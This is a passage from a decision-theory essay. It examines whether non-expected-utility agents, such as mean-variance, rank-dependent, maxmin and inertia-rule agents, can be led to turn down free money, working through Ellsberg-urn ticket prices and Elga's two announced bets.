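If we treat "$1,001 when it expected $11" as a different outcome from a plain $1,001, we can call this quantity the outcome's utility. Getting $1 from the ticket has a utility of 1 − 0.01 × 10² = 0, so the disappointment cancels the dollar. Winning has a utility of 1,001 − 0.01 × 990² = −8,800. On this account, the agent refuses because winning would be about as bad as losing $8,800.

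Economists have proposed theories in which disappointment affects choice, but in Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's version, a result below expectations brings disappointment and one above them brings elation (Starmer 2000, *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*). Our agent would instead have to hate pleasant surprises as much as unpleasant ones of the same size. We can write that attitude down, so the reduction isn't strictly impossible, but it's hard to see why anyone would believe in it except to save expected utility. It also fails John Broome's test unless hating a surprise win of $990 is a reasonable ground for turning the money down.

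### Repairing the mean-variance rule

Economists who like the mean-variance rule have mostly tried to fix this. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, start from a smaller example with four equally likely states and a penalty of one times the variance. Option f pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, and option g pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The agent scores f at 1.25 and g at 0.5625, so it prefers f. Someone who holds f wouldn't strictly be getting free money by switching to g, since the two pay the same in three states. But if we add 50 cents to every payoff of g, it pays more than f in every state, and the agent still prefers f because g's score rises only to 1.0625.

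The same paper shows how this affects an investor who divides her wealth between cash and one risky asset. At first the asset has a 10% chance of its best possible return, which is 5%, and the investor borrows to put 208% of her wealth into it. If that best return rises to 10% and everything else stays the same, she cuts her holding to 136%. At a best return of 200%, she holds less than 6%. Some reduction may be sensible, because the higher return in the best state lets her protect herself in the others, but this investor gives up almost all of her holding because the asset has improved.

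Their repair lets the agent ignore part of a payoff. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) describes the agent as setting aside a non-negative amount in each state so that what remains has the highest possible mean-variance score. For our ticket, the agent ignores the part of the bonus above about $50.51, gets a score of 1.25, and accepts. The repair changes nothing where the original rule already prefers more money to less. In the portfolio example, an investor using the repaired rule reduces her holding to 184% and keeps it there however high the best return goes.

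The repaired agent never refuses free money. If accepting an offer adds at least $1 in every state, it raises the score by at least 1, because the agent could ignore any gain beyond the sure dollar.

It is still not an expected-utility agent. It gives our ticket the same score whether the bonus is $51 or $1,000, although it prefers a sure $1,001 to a sure $52. An expected-utility agent could ignore the difference only if it gave winning zero probability, and then it wouldn't value the first $50 of the bonus either. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) notes more generally that the repaired rule can leave an agent indifferent to extra money in some states. Such an agent might turn down a free upgrade from the smaller bonus to the larger one. That would be odd, but the upgrade adds nothing in 99% of cases, so it isn't free money in the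 strict sense.

### Weighting each probability separately

The second example comes from the way people seem to treat chances. Someone may care more about the difference between 99% and certainty than about the difference between 50% and 51%. Expected utility already replaces each sum of money with its utility, so it seems natural to replace each probability with a weight as well. If w(p) is the weight for a probability p, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, the agent scores a gamble at

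w(p₁)u(x₁) + w(p₂)u(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ).

Suppose utility equals dollars and a probability of one half gets a weight of 0.42. A ticket that pays $100 on tails and $101 on heads then scores 0.42 × 100 + 0.42 × 101 = 84.42, while a sure $100 scores 100. The agent therefore prefers the sure $100, even though the ticket pays at least as much and perhaps a dollar more. The agent also prefers a sure $85 to the ticket, which is a refusal of free money in the strict sense because the agent gives up at least $15 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

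No expected-utility agent that prefers both $100 and $101 to $85 does this, for the same reason that none could refuse the mean-variance ticket. But the example depends on the agent comparing totals. If it already has $85 and considers only what an offer would add, it sees a gain of $15 or $16, which scores 13.02. That is better than gaining nothing, so it accepts. Anyone who proposes this agent as an example therefore has to say whether it scores final sums or changes.

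The agent loses value because its two weights add up to only 0.84. As long as the two prizes differ by even a cent, the ticket scores about 84. When they become equal, the agent has a sure $100, with a weight of one, and the score jumps to 100. *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1989) uses this jump to show that any weighting function other than w(p) = p has the same problem. For some pair of chances, the weight of the two together differs from the sum of their weights. If the combined weight is larger, lowering the better prize until it equals the worse one raises the score. If it is smaller, raising the worse prize until it equals the better one lowers the score.

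Weights that add up to more than 1 produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the same agent gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.15. A gamble with ten equally likely prizes of $91, $92 and so on up to $100 scores 0.15 × 955 = 143.25. The agent would choose the gamble over a sure $140, although it can't pay more than $100.

Requiring the weights to add up to one turns the rule into expected utility, as Diecidue and Wakker (2001) prove in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*. Suppose a gamble has three different prizes, with chances p, q and the remainder. If the first two prizes are made equal, the gamble has only two prizes, with chances p + q and the same remainder. The weights must add up to one in both cases, and the remainder has the same weight in both, so w(p) + w(q) = w(p + q). The only non-negative function with this property for all chances, and with w(1) = 1, is w(p) = p.

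Handa (1977) proposed a theory with separate weights in *Risk, Probabilities, and a New Theory of Cardinal Utility*, and Fishburn (1978) replied in *On Handa's "New Theory of Cardinal Utility"*. Diecidue and Wakker credit Fishburn with the objection about dominated choices. Wakker traces the idea of separate weights to papers from 1948 and 1955 but doesn't know who first noticed the fault.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky met the same problem in 1979 with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. They assumed that people discard any option they can see is dominated before weighing the rest. With this rule added, our agent no longer keeps $85 when it could have the ticket that pays $100 or $101.

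The agent can still end up with the $85 in two steps. A coin toss for $202 or nothing scores 0.42 × 202 = 84.84. The agent swaps its ticket, which scores 84.42, for the coin toss, then swaps the coin toss for a sure $85. Neither swap involves a dominated option, so the patch doesn't stop them. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that their theory allowed indirect violations of this kind.

### Quiggin's repair

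Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, which he set out in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982), is a better solution. Order the prizes from best to worst, so that x₁ is the best and xₙ the worst. The weight of the prize xⱼ is

πⱼ = w(p₁ + … + pⱼ) − w(p₁ + … + pⱼ₋₁),

and the agent scores the gamble at

π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ).

The function w now applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given prize. Each prize's weight is the amount w increases when that prize is included. The weights add up to one because every term cancels except w(1) and w(0).

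The ticket's better prize, $101, has a weight of w(0.5) = 0.42, and its $100 prize has a weight of w(1) − w(0.5) = 0.58. The ticket's score is 0.42 × 101 + 0.58 × 100 = 100.42, so the agent takes it over a sure $100, and therefore over $85.

Wakker argues that Quiggin's rule draws the right analogy between weighting probabilities and assigning utility to money. Expected utility applies the utility function to the total sum the agent would have, rather than transforming each extra dollar separately and adding up the results. Quiggin's rule likewise applies the weighting function to the total probability of getting at least a given prize.

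A second way of calculating the score shows why an agent following this rule never turns down free money. It starts with the utility of the worst prize, which is the least the agent can get. For each step up to a better prize, it adds the extra utility times the weight of the chance of getting at least that far. The ticket is a sure $100 plus a 50% chance of another dollar, so it scores 100 + 0.42 × 1. If the agent becomes better off in every state, its chance of getting at least any given sum can't fall, and for some sums that chance rises. The score must then rise, provided that w and u are increasing.

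The weights also have a natural interpretation. Diecidue and Wakker describe a pessimist who faces equal chances of $30, $20 and $10, and gives these prizes weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the $20 prize were replaced by $0, $10 would no longer be the worst prize, and the pessimist would give it less attention. Under separate weighting, the $10 prize would keep the same weight because its probability would be unchanged.

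Quiggin's agent is still able to depart from expected utility. Take a very pessimistic one with w(p) = p³ and utility equal to money, and give it Allais's gambles from earlier, in millions of euros. The sure million (A) scores 1, while B, with its 10% chance of five million, 89% chance of one million and 1% chance of nothing, scores

0.10³ × 5 + (0.99³ − 0.10³) × 1 ≈ 0.974.

So it picks A. In the other pair, an 11% chance of one million (C) scores 0.0013 and a 10% chance of five million (D) scores 0.005, so it picks D, completing the Allais pattern. This agent still accepts the ticket that the mean-variance agent refused, because it values the 1% chance of another $1,000 at a tenth of a cent and adds that to the sure dollar.

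### Refusals as defects

Theorists repaired these rules because they regard a rule that refuses a single sure gain as broken. Starmer defines monotonicity as the property that an agent always prefers gamble A to gamble B if A offers at least as good a chance as B of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some level. According to Starmer, it is widely held that any satisfactory theory of choice under risk should have this property, whether the theory is meant to describe people or to advise them.

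Monotonicity is stronger than a rule to take free money, since it also requires swaps like the earlier one from a 1/2 to a 5/6 chance of winning $100. So an agent following any theory with this property accepts any single offer of free money when the chances are known.

Starmer describes a wave of new theories at the end of the 1970s, prompted by experiments in which people showed patterns like Allais's. In most of these theories, theorists gave up independence but deliberately kept monotonicity. Diecidue and Wakker make avoiding implausible violations of dominance part of their first requirement for a decision model, ahead of fitting the evidence. In the published 2009 version of their paper, Maccheroni and colleagues call mean-variance preferences "not economically meaningful" where they are not monotone.

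An agent that follows the maxmin rule, which doesn't assume known chances, also accepts any offer that leaves it better off in every state. Accepting has a higher expected utility than refusing under each probability function in the agent's set, so its lowest expected utility is higher too.

The respected alternatives to expected utility all accept any single sure gain, but this doesn't show that agents who refuse one must be maximising expected utility. The alternatives agree because theorists excluded theories that allow such refusals. The mean-variance agent has a definite rule of choice and refuses money that no expected-utility agent with the same preferences over sure sums would refuse. If the challenge is only to find a concrete agent that turns down free money and isn't an expected-utility maximiser, the mean-variance agent meets it.

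A challenger may reasonably want a stronger example, since few people would defend the agent's refusal as rational, and a repair to its rule stops the refusal without turning it into an expected-utility agent. The pessimist with w(p) = p³ shows that an agent can give up independence and still take every free ticket. A more interesting example would be an agent that satisfies monotonicity in each choice but still leaves free money behind. Monotonicity compares the options within one decision, so it doesn't guarantee that a series of separately reasonable decisions will add up to a reasonable total.

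## Bets refused one by one that would gain together

An agent can accept each individual offer of free money and still miss a sure gain over a series of offers. The critic in *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* thought the poster's agent would do this, and built an example from the prices at which that agent trades.

Each ticket pays $9 if the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn has the right colour. As before, both of the agent's probability functions give red 1/3, but one gives green 4/9 and blue 2/9, and the other reverses these. A green ticket is worth $4 on average under the first function and $2 under the second. The agent trades only at prices acceptable under both, so it pays at most $2 for a green ticket and wants at least $4 to sell one, since selling means promising to pay the $9 if the ticket wins. Green-or-blue has probability 2/3 under both functions, so the agent's buying and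 selling prices for that ticket are the same.

| $9 ticket on | Buys at up to | Sells at no less than |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $3 | $3 |
| Green | $2 | $4 |
| Blue | $2 | $4 |
| Red or green | $5 | $7 |
| Red or blue | $5 | $7 |
| Green or blue | $6 | $6 |

Nobody can use these prices to make the agent lose for certain. Under either of its probability functions, every trade in the table at least breaks even on average, so any collection of these trades does too. A collection that lost money whatever happened would have a negative average. The agent pays at most $5 in total for a red ticket and a green one, and charges at least $7 for a red-or-green ticket, so it would not sell the combined ticket for less than it paid for the separate ones, contrary to what the critic first supposed.

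This argument concerns trades that the agent judges by the table, without learning anything new between them. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that under general conditions such agents will still give up something they could have kept for free, and gain nothing in return.

### The 99 cents

The critic offered the agent a green ticket for $2.50, a blue ticket for $2.50 and a red ticket for $3.01. Each costs more than the agent will pay, so it refuses all three. The table gives the gain or loss from different purchases.

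| Purchase | Red ball | Green ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Green ticket | −$2.50 | $6.50 | −$2.50 |
| Blue ticket | −$2.50 | −$2.50 | $6.50 |
| Red ticket | $5.99 | −$3.01 | −$3.01 |
| Green and blue tickets | −$5 | $4 | $4 |
| All three tickets | $0.99 | $0.99 | $0.99 |

The three tickets cost $8.01 and pay $9 whichever ball comes out, so the agent misses a sure gain of 99 cents. The agent's buying prices for the three colours add up to only $7, so it would have missed almost $2 if the critic had offered each ticket at just above its buying price.

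The agent would accept all three tickets as a package, because paying $8.01 for $9 is a gain under both probability functions. It would also buy the green and blue tickets together for $5, since the pair is worth $6 to it. The poster asked why anyone would then add the red one. The pair gains $1 on average, and adding the red ticket at $3.01 reduces that to 99 cents, although it removes the risk of losing $5. An expected-utility agent that thinks the colours equally likely, and whose utility is its number of dollars, would also buy green and blue but not red.

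The critic replied that packages were irrelevant because the green ticket was offered before the blue one. The poster then asked what would happen if the second offer never came.

### A left boot without a right one

The poster illustrated this with boots. Suppose a pair is worth $30 to you, and you can buy a single left boot for $14.50. You turn it down because you don't expect to find a match. A day later a matching right boot is on sale for the same price, but the left one is gone, so you turn down the right one too. The two boots would have cost $29, but it seems wrong to say you turned down a free dollar.

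Refusing to buy a single boot can maximise expected utility. If a lone boot is worth nothing to you, buying the left one gains you $1 if you can then buy the right one at the same price, and loses you $14.50 if you can't. Buying is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the right boot at that price is above 14.5/15.5, or about 94%.

The analogy also reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. Let a red ticket be a pair of boots, a green ticket two left boots and a blue ticket two right boots. Someone who wants pairs prefers red to green. They also prefer green-or-blue to red-or-blue, because the first makes two pairs and the second only one. Similarly, the agent will pay more for a blue ticket, up to $4, once it holds a green one to match it with.

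The critic came to accept that the agent had only been offered the wrong boots in the wrong order, but described it as giving extra value to known proportions. The analogy looks weakest here, because one boot is of little use without the other, whereas $9 from a green ticket buys the same amount whether or not you also hold a blue one.

I don't think this defeats the poster's reply, because bets that pay money can complement each other too. Fire insurance is worth more to someone who owns a house. A risk-averse expected-utility agent will pay more for a blue ticket when it already holds a green one, because the blue ticket pays in a state where the green one doesn't. The analogy shows that refusing the parts of a good package can be sensible, but not that unknown chances are a good reason to refuse them.

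### An expected-utility agent that refuses the same tickets

Beliefs alone can't explain why an expected-utility agent would refuse all three of the critic's offers. If the agent's utility is the number of dollars it has, it refuses a green ticket at $2.50 only if it gives green a probability of at most 2.50/9, or 27.8%. The limit is the same for blue, and 3.01/9, or 33.4%, for red. These limits add up to 89%, but the agent's probabilities for the three colours must add up to 100%, because the ball is certain to be one of them.

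Some caution about risk makes up the difference. Suppose an agent thinks the colours equally likely and its utility for gaining m dollars is −e^(−0.1m). Refusing an offer has a utility of −1. Buying a ticket on one colour at a price of c dollars has an expected utility of

−e^(0.1c) × (2/3 + 1/3 × e^(−0.9)) ≈ −0.802 × e^(0.1c).

At $2.50 this is about −1.03, and at $3.01 it is about −1.08. Both are below −1, so the agent refuses all three tickets when they are offered one at a time. Buying the package has a utility of −e^(−0.099), or about −0.91, so the agent accepts it. These are the same choices the poster's agent makes. The most it will pay for any one colour is $2.20, so it could miss a sure gain of nearly $2.40 if someone priced the three tickets just above $2.20 each.

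This agent is so cautious that it would turn down a coin toss that lost it $7 on tails, however much it won on heads. Neville had the same problem. But its three refusals are consistent with maximising expected utility, which is all we need to show here.

The agents come apart when we look at more of their prices.

| $9 ticket on | Poster's agent buys | Poster's agent sells | Cautious agent buys | Cautious agent sells |
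|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $3.00 | $3.00 | $2.20 | $3.96 |
| Green | $2.00 | $4.00 | $2.20 | $3.96 |
| Red or green | $5.00 | $7.00 | $5.04 | $6.80 |
| Green or blue | $6.00 | $6.00 | $5.04 | $6.80 |

The two agents' prices for tickets with unknown chances are within about 20 cents of each other. But the cautious agent treats red exactly as it treats green, so it would neither buy nor sell a red ticket at $3, while the poster's agent would do both.

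The poster's agent will buy a red ticket for $2.50 but not a green one. The two purchases have the same possible gain and loss, so an expected-utility agent that likes money would do this only if it thought red more likely than green. The poster's agent will also sell a red ticket for $3.50 but not a green one. Since a seller wants the ticket to lose, an expected-utility agent would do that only if it thought red less likely than green. These prices follow Ellsberg's pattern, and no single probability function allows both choices, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

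The argument assumes that the offers tell the agent nothing about the urn. Suppose instead that an expected-utility agent suspects that the other trader has looked inside. When the trader wants to sell it a green ticket, it lowers its probability for green to 2/9, and when the trader wants to buy one, it raises that probability to 4/9. Offers on red or on green-or-blue don't change its probabilities for them, because it knows how many balls are red and that the other 60 are green or blue. This agent would quote every price in the poster's table while updating one probability function by Bayes' rule.

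The poster granted that such beliefs would explain the choices, but denied holding them. The thread's setup has no informed opponent, and the poster would make the same choices anyway. One could test this by rolling a die to choose which ticket comes up for sale and at what price. A suspicious agent should then narrow the gap between its buying and selling prices for green, while an ambiguity-averse agent should keep it.

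We can also re-describe the outcomes. The lower of two values equals their average minus half the gap between them, so the poster's agent values a green ticket at $3 minus a $1 charge for unknown chances. If we count "held a bet at unknown odds" as part of the outcome, with a cost of $1, the agent maximises expected utility. The critic's remark about known proportions amounts to this. Whether this explains ambiguity aversion or only renames it depends on whether unknown odds are a good reason to treat the same $9 as a worse outcome, which is Broome's question.

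### Paying agents to swap

The thread's other attempted example was the subsidy for swapping a bet with a known even chance for one with a chance of a half, give or take a quarter. The commenter who proposed it knew that a single agent might lose by swapping, but argued from symmetry that after two agents swapped, there would still be one agent with each bet, and both would be richer by a tenth of the prize. Removing their ambiguity aversion for that one trade would therefore leave everyone better off.

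Together, the two agents hold the same bets before and after the swap, so the subsidy is free money for the pair, though not for either agent alone, and each decides for itself. The agent with the known bet values the other bet at its worst chance of winning, a quarter. Adding the subsidy of a tenth brings that to 0.35, which is less than the half its current bet is worth.

Two expected-utility agents can together turn down free money in the same way. In the poster's rock example, a trade would leave two people with the same rock and $100 between them, plus $20 in subsidies. The person with the $100 still refuses unless the rock is worth more than $90 to them, and nobody would call that irrational.

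The poster then reversed the example. The subsidy is still a tenth, but one agent now holds a bet whose chance of winning is a half, give or take a quarter, and the other holds a bet with a known chance of a quarter. An expected-utility agent that puts the uncertain chance at a half won't trade that bet for one worth a quarter plus the subsidy. Ambiguity-averse agents do swap, because they value the uncertain bet at its worst case, a quarter, so each gains a tenth. If missing the subsidy showed that a decision rule was defective, expected utility would be defective too.

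Another complaint in the thread seems more damaging. An expected-utility agent whose utility is proportional to money can offer to buy or sell at one price, plus a small fee. An ambiguity-averse agent needs a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, so customers will trade with the expected-utility agent instead. This is a real commercial disadvantage, but it consists of missed profits, which depend on who wants to trade.

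### A range of prices with no trade

The same gap appears in finance. In *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1992) considered an investor who can buy an uncertain asset or sell it short, which means selling it now and owing its value later. An ambiguity-averse investor does neither over a range of prices. The agent that stayed out of the market at both $0.20 and −$0.20 was a simple case of this.

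*The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) uses an example from Mukerji and Tallon. An asset pays $1 in a low state and $3 in a high one. The investor gives the low state a weight of 0.3 and the high state 0.4, then assigns the remaining 0.3 to whichever state is worse for the position they are considering.

Buying: 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $3 = $1.80

Selling short: 0.3 × $1 + 0.7 × $3 = $2.40

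The low state is worse for a buyer, so the investor buys only below $1.80. The high state is worse for a short seller, who will owe $3, so the investor sells only above $2.40. Between those prices, the investor does neither. Chateauneuf and Ventura prove that the result holds under weaker assumptions than Dow and Werlang made, and that it extends to assets with negative payoffs, such as the losses an insurer takes on for a premium.

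An expected-utility investor with a smooth utility curve stays out at only one price. A smooth curve is almost straight over very small changes in wealth, so if the price is even slightly below the asset's expected value, buying a tiny amount is worthwhile. The cautious agent refused tickets over a wide range of prices only because it had to buy a whole ticket or none. If it could buy part of a $2.50 green ticket, it would buy about 29% of it, for 73 cents. The poster's agent would still buy nothing, because any share of the ticket has a negative expected gain under one of its probability functions.

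An agent with a smooth utility curve that refuses even the smallest share of a green ticket priced at $2.50 must give green a probability of at most 27.8%. The limits for the three colours are then the same as those we found for an agent with no aversion to risk, and they add up to only 89%. So if the tickets are divisible and the offers carry no information, the three refusals in the critic's example are enough to rule out every expected-utility agent with a smooth curve.

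An agent whose utility curve bends sharply at its current wealth can still refuse all three, because even a tiny loss hurts it noticeably more than a tiny gain helps. Mukerji and Tallon look for an observable difference between staying out for this reason and staying out because of ambiguity. The red ticket on Ellsberg's urn provides one. If the bend is sharp enough, the agent will stay out at both $2.90 and $3.10, although it knows the chance of red, whereas the poster's agent buys at $2.90 and sells at $3.10.

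### What the agent knew at the first offer

Dow and Werlang's investor can miss a sure gain in the same way as the poster's agent. Suppose the asset in the example costs $1.90 on Monday and $2.30 on Tuesday. Buying on Monday and selling on Tuesday would earn 40 cents whatever the asset paid, yet the investor doesn't trade on either day. But on Monday they don't know Tuesday's price, and if it falls, they may be left with an asset that cost $1.90 and pays $1.

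We can work out how much the poster's agent would need to know. Suppose someone offers it a green ticket at $2.50, and it knows that there is a chance q, unrelated to the draw, of a later offer of a blue ticket at $2.50. If both offers come, the pair gains $1 on average under either probability function. If the blue ticket never comes, the green ticket alone loses 50 cents on average under the less favourable function. An agent that looks ahead therefore buys the green ticket if

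q × 1 − (1 − q) × 0.50 > 0,

which means that q must be above 1/3. Below that, it refuses for much the same reason that you refused the left boot.

The refusals in the thread therefore rule out expected-utility maximisation only if we add the agent's other prices or let it buy shares of a ticket. They don't show it turning down free money, because each ticket could have lost, and when the agent refused the first one, nobody had told it that the other two were coming. The 99 cents would count as free money only if the agent knew before answering that it would get all three offers, at those prices and on the same draw.

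## Two bets announced in advance

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Adam Elga, 2010) describes a case in which the agent knows all its offers in advance. The offers are two bets on some claim H, for instance that it will rain tomorrow.

| The agent takes | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

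A trader offers the agent Bet A and, as soon as the agent answers, Bet B. The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming. It learns nothing about H between them, doesn't rethink its opinion, and values money in proportion to the amount. Taking a bet has no bearing on whether H is true, which excludes cases such as a baseball player betting on a series they will play in.

An agent that refuses both bets ends up $5 poorer than if it had accepted both, whether or not it rains. Elga claims that a rational agent will accept at least one of the bets, but not necessarily both, since someone almost certain of rain can sensibly take Bet B alone.

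The bets work like the Monday and Tuesday trades described earlier, except that the agent knows both prices in advance. Taking Bet B amounts to buying a ticket for $10 that pays $25 if H is true, and taking Bet A amounts to selling that ticket for $15.

### Why no expected-utility agent refuses both

If p is the agent's probability for H, the expected gains are:

Bet A: −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p

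Bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

An expected-utility agent refuses A only if p is at least 60% and refuses B only if p is at most 40%. It can't refuse both, because no single probability meets both conditions.

Caution about risk doesn't change this, as long as the agent looks ahead. Take the cautious agent from the urn example, whose utility for m dollars is −e^(−0.1m), and suppose it thinks H has a 50% chance. Either bet alone has an expected utility of about −1.47, which is worse than the −1 it gets by refusing. But if it already held Bet A, it would add Bet B, because together they guarantee $5, which has a utility of about −0.61. It can foresee this, so it accepts A and then B.

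The same reasoning applies to every utility function u that rises with money. If the agent accepts A, it will later either accept B too and get a sure $5, or decline B because it considers A alone at least as good as a sure $5. So accepting A is worth at least u(5), which is more than the u(0) it gets by refusing both.

The argument depends on Elga's conditions. If the cautious agent thought there was less than about a 54% chance of being offered B, it would refuse A, and then refuse B if offered it.

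New evidence between the offers would also make a difference. Suppose an agent that values money in proportion to its amount gives rain a 70% chance and will see a weather forecast after the first offer but before the second. It thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a dry forecast, which would lower its probability of rain to 30%, and a two-in-three chance of a wet one, which would raise it to 90%. If it refuses Bet A, it can take Bet B after a wet forecast and decline it after a dry one, for an average gain of $8.33. If it accepts Bet A, its best average gain is $5.83. It therefore refuses Bet A and, if the forecast is dry, refuses Bet B too. Its plan isn't dominated, because after a wet forecast it would have held Bet B, with a good chance of winning $15.

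### The maxmin rule with and without foresight

Elga argues against the view that evidence can be too thin to support any exact probability. Imagine that a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems wrong to insist on an exact probability, such as 54%, that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers would say that a sensible person would instead have a range of probabilities, perhaps from 10% to 80%. Suppose our agent has that range for H.

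A maxmin agent whose choices are myopic, meaning that it decides on each offer as if it were the last, refuses both bets:

Bet A at 80%: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15 = −5

Bet B at 10%: 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.5

Each bet's worst case is below zero, so the agent refuses both and misses the sure $5. But this isn't a good example, because the agent ignores an offer it knows is coming. The cautious expected-utility agent would also refuse both bets if it were equally short-sighted.

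A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) sets out what such an agent would do about Bet B if it followed the maxmin rule.

| When Bet B arrives | Worst case if it takes B | Worst case if it refuses B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds Bet A | $5 | −$5 | Takes B |
| It holds nothing | −$7.50 | $0 | Refuses B |

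Before it answers the first offer, the agent can work out that accepting A will lead to both bets and a sure $5, while refusing A will lead to nothing. It therefore accepts both bets.

Elga originally listed the maxmin rule among those that allow an agent to refuse both bets. He withdrew this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction. The errata also mention a different problem, that a maxmin agent will sometimes pay to avoid information.

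The result doesn't depend on the range. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that a sophisticated maxmin agent never refuses both bets if it remembers what it chose, knows its own opinions, and is certain that it will keep them and choose rationally later. If its lowest probability for H is above 40%, it will take B after refusing A. Otherwise, it accepts A, because the lowest expected value of refusing A is no better than zero, while that of accepting A is at least $5, since the agent can add B whenever A alone would be worse than that.

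Foresight also helps with the three tickets on Ellsberg's urn. If the trader had announced them all in advance, and the poster's agent followed the maxmin rule at each step, the agent would buy green and blue and refuse only red. It would give up the sure 99 cents for a bet that gains $4 if either colour is drawn, so it wouldn't be refusing free money.

Mahtani accepts these calculations but doubts that people with vague opinions can predict their own choices. Someone who has only glimpsed a jar of sweets and must guess whether it holds at least 150 will answer on a whim, and could easily have answered differently. According to Mahtani, our answers to bets are typically just as unstable when our probabilities cover a range. If so, someone deciding about Bet A can't know what they will do about Bet B, and the argument from foresight fails.

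This seems a fair objection to using the maxmin rule to describe ordinary people. It has less force against an agent stipulated to follow the rule, since that agent's choices are predictable. With the numbers here, the agent doesn't even need to predict its choice on Bet B accurately. If it expected to toss a coin over Bet B whether or not it accepted Bet A, its worst case would be $0 if it accepted A and −$3.75 if it refused, so it would still accept A.

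### The inertia rule

The economist Truman Bewley proposed the rule that an agent keeps what it already has unless the alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability function in its set. The steps below are our own application of that rule. They use the value of each possible holding at the two ends of the range.

| The agent ends up with | Value if H is 10% likely | Value if H is 80% likely |
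|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Bet A alone | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B alone | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |

We can start with the second offer, where an agent that accepted A decides whether to add B. If H is 10% likely, A alone is worth $12.50, while both bets together are worth only $5. Adding B is therefore an improvement under some probability functions but not all, so the agent keeps A alone.

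Now suppose the agent refused Bet A, so it holds no bet when Bet B is offered. It refuses Bet B too, which has an expected value of −$7.50 if H is 10% likely.

The agent can therefore predict that it will refuse B whatever it does about A. At the first offer, it chooses between A alone and nothing. If H is 80% likely, A alone is worth −$5, so accepting isn't better under every function. The agent refuses A, then B, and ends up with nothing.

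Knowing about both bets in advance doesn't help the inertia agent, because it gives no weight to the fact that Bet B makes Bet A safer. A maxmin agent compares worst cases, and adding B removes the worst case of holding A. The inertia agent looks at what B adds under each probability function separately. B adds 25p − 10 whether or not the agent holds A, and this is a loss when p is 10%.

The agent refuses both of Elga's bets whenever its range for H includes both 40% and 60%. If the range is narrower, the trader can get the agent to refuse both trades by changing the prices. With a range from 70% to 75%, the agent won't buy a ticket that pays $1 if H is true for 72 cents or sell one for 73 cents, so it misses a sure gain of one cent. With a wider range, from 10% to 80%, the trader could offer to sell the $25 ticket for $2.50 and buy it back for $20. The agent would refuse both trades and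 miss a sure $17.50.

We have already seen that no expected-utility agent refuses both bets under Elga's conditions. The proof used the fact that if such an agent holds A and declines B, it must consider A alone at least as good as a sure $5. The inertia agent declines B without believing this. It has no preference between A alone and the $5, just as someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album.

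The agent does want money, since it would accept a sure $5 as a single offer. It would also accept the two bets as a package, because the package is worth $5 under every probability function. To explain its behaviour as expected-utility maximisation by re-describing the outcomes, we would have to say that $5 from two separate bets is worse than $5 from one package. Perhaps making a bet at unknown odds feels as bad as losing $3. An expected-utility agent that felt this way and gave H a probability of 50% would refuse both bets. But it would accept them if we multiplied the stakes by ten, while the inertia agent would still refuse.

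### Was the $5 ever on offer?

Elga's main premise is that refusing both bets is irrational. Elga admits to having no further argument for it and can only invite readers to imagine the case vividly and agree. Chandler thinks this is too little support for a premise that would rule out every theory on which rational people can have a range of probabilities.

Chandler argues that the premise doesn't follow from the principle that a rational agent never chooses a dominated option, because that principle covers single choices and the agent never faces a single choice between $5 and nothing. At the first offer, it can accept A, which leaves it with A alone or both bets (a sure $5), or refuse A, which leaves it with B alone or nothing. By the second offer, only one of these pairs is still possible, and neither pair includes both the sure $5 and nothing.

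This is correct, and it explains how an agent can satisfy every condition on single choices and still end up with a dominated result. Whether the agent has turned down free money depends on whether it could have had the $5. The trader would have let it accept both bets and no chance event would have prevented it, so the only obstacle was what the agent itself would have done next.

By the usual standard, the inertia agent turns down $5, even though it knows it won't take the final step needed to get the money. Someone might object that an agent can't get a result if it knows this. But if a prize-winner doesn't collect a prize because they know they would refuse it at the counter, we would normally say they turned it down.

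### Rules that allow the refusal without requiring it

Many philosophers and statisticians prefer rules that leave some choices open. Under the main condition of Isaac Levi's rule, an agent may choose any option that is best under at least one of its probability functions. Under a looser rule associated with Peter Walley, it may choose any option that no single alternative beats under every function.

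These conditions agree when there are only two options but can differ when there are more. Levi's condition forbids Battigalli's option c, the sure 2, because no belief makes it the best option. But Walley's rule allows c if the agent's set of beliefs includes both being sure of right, in which case c beats a, and being sure of left, in which case c beats b.

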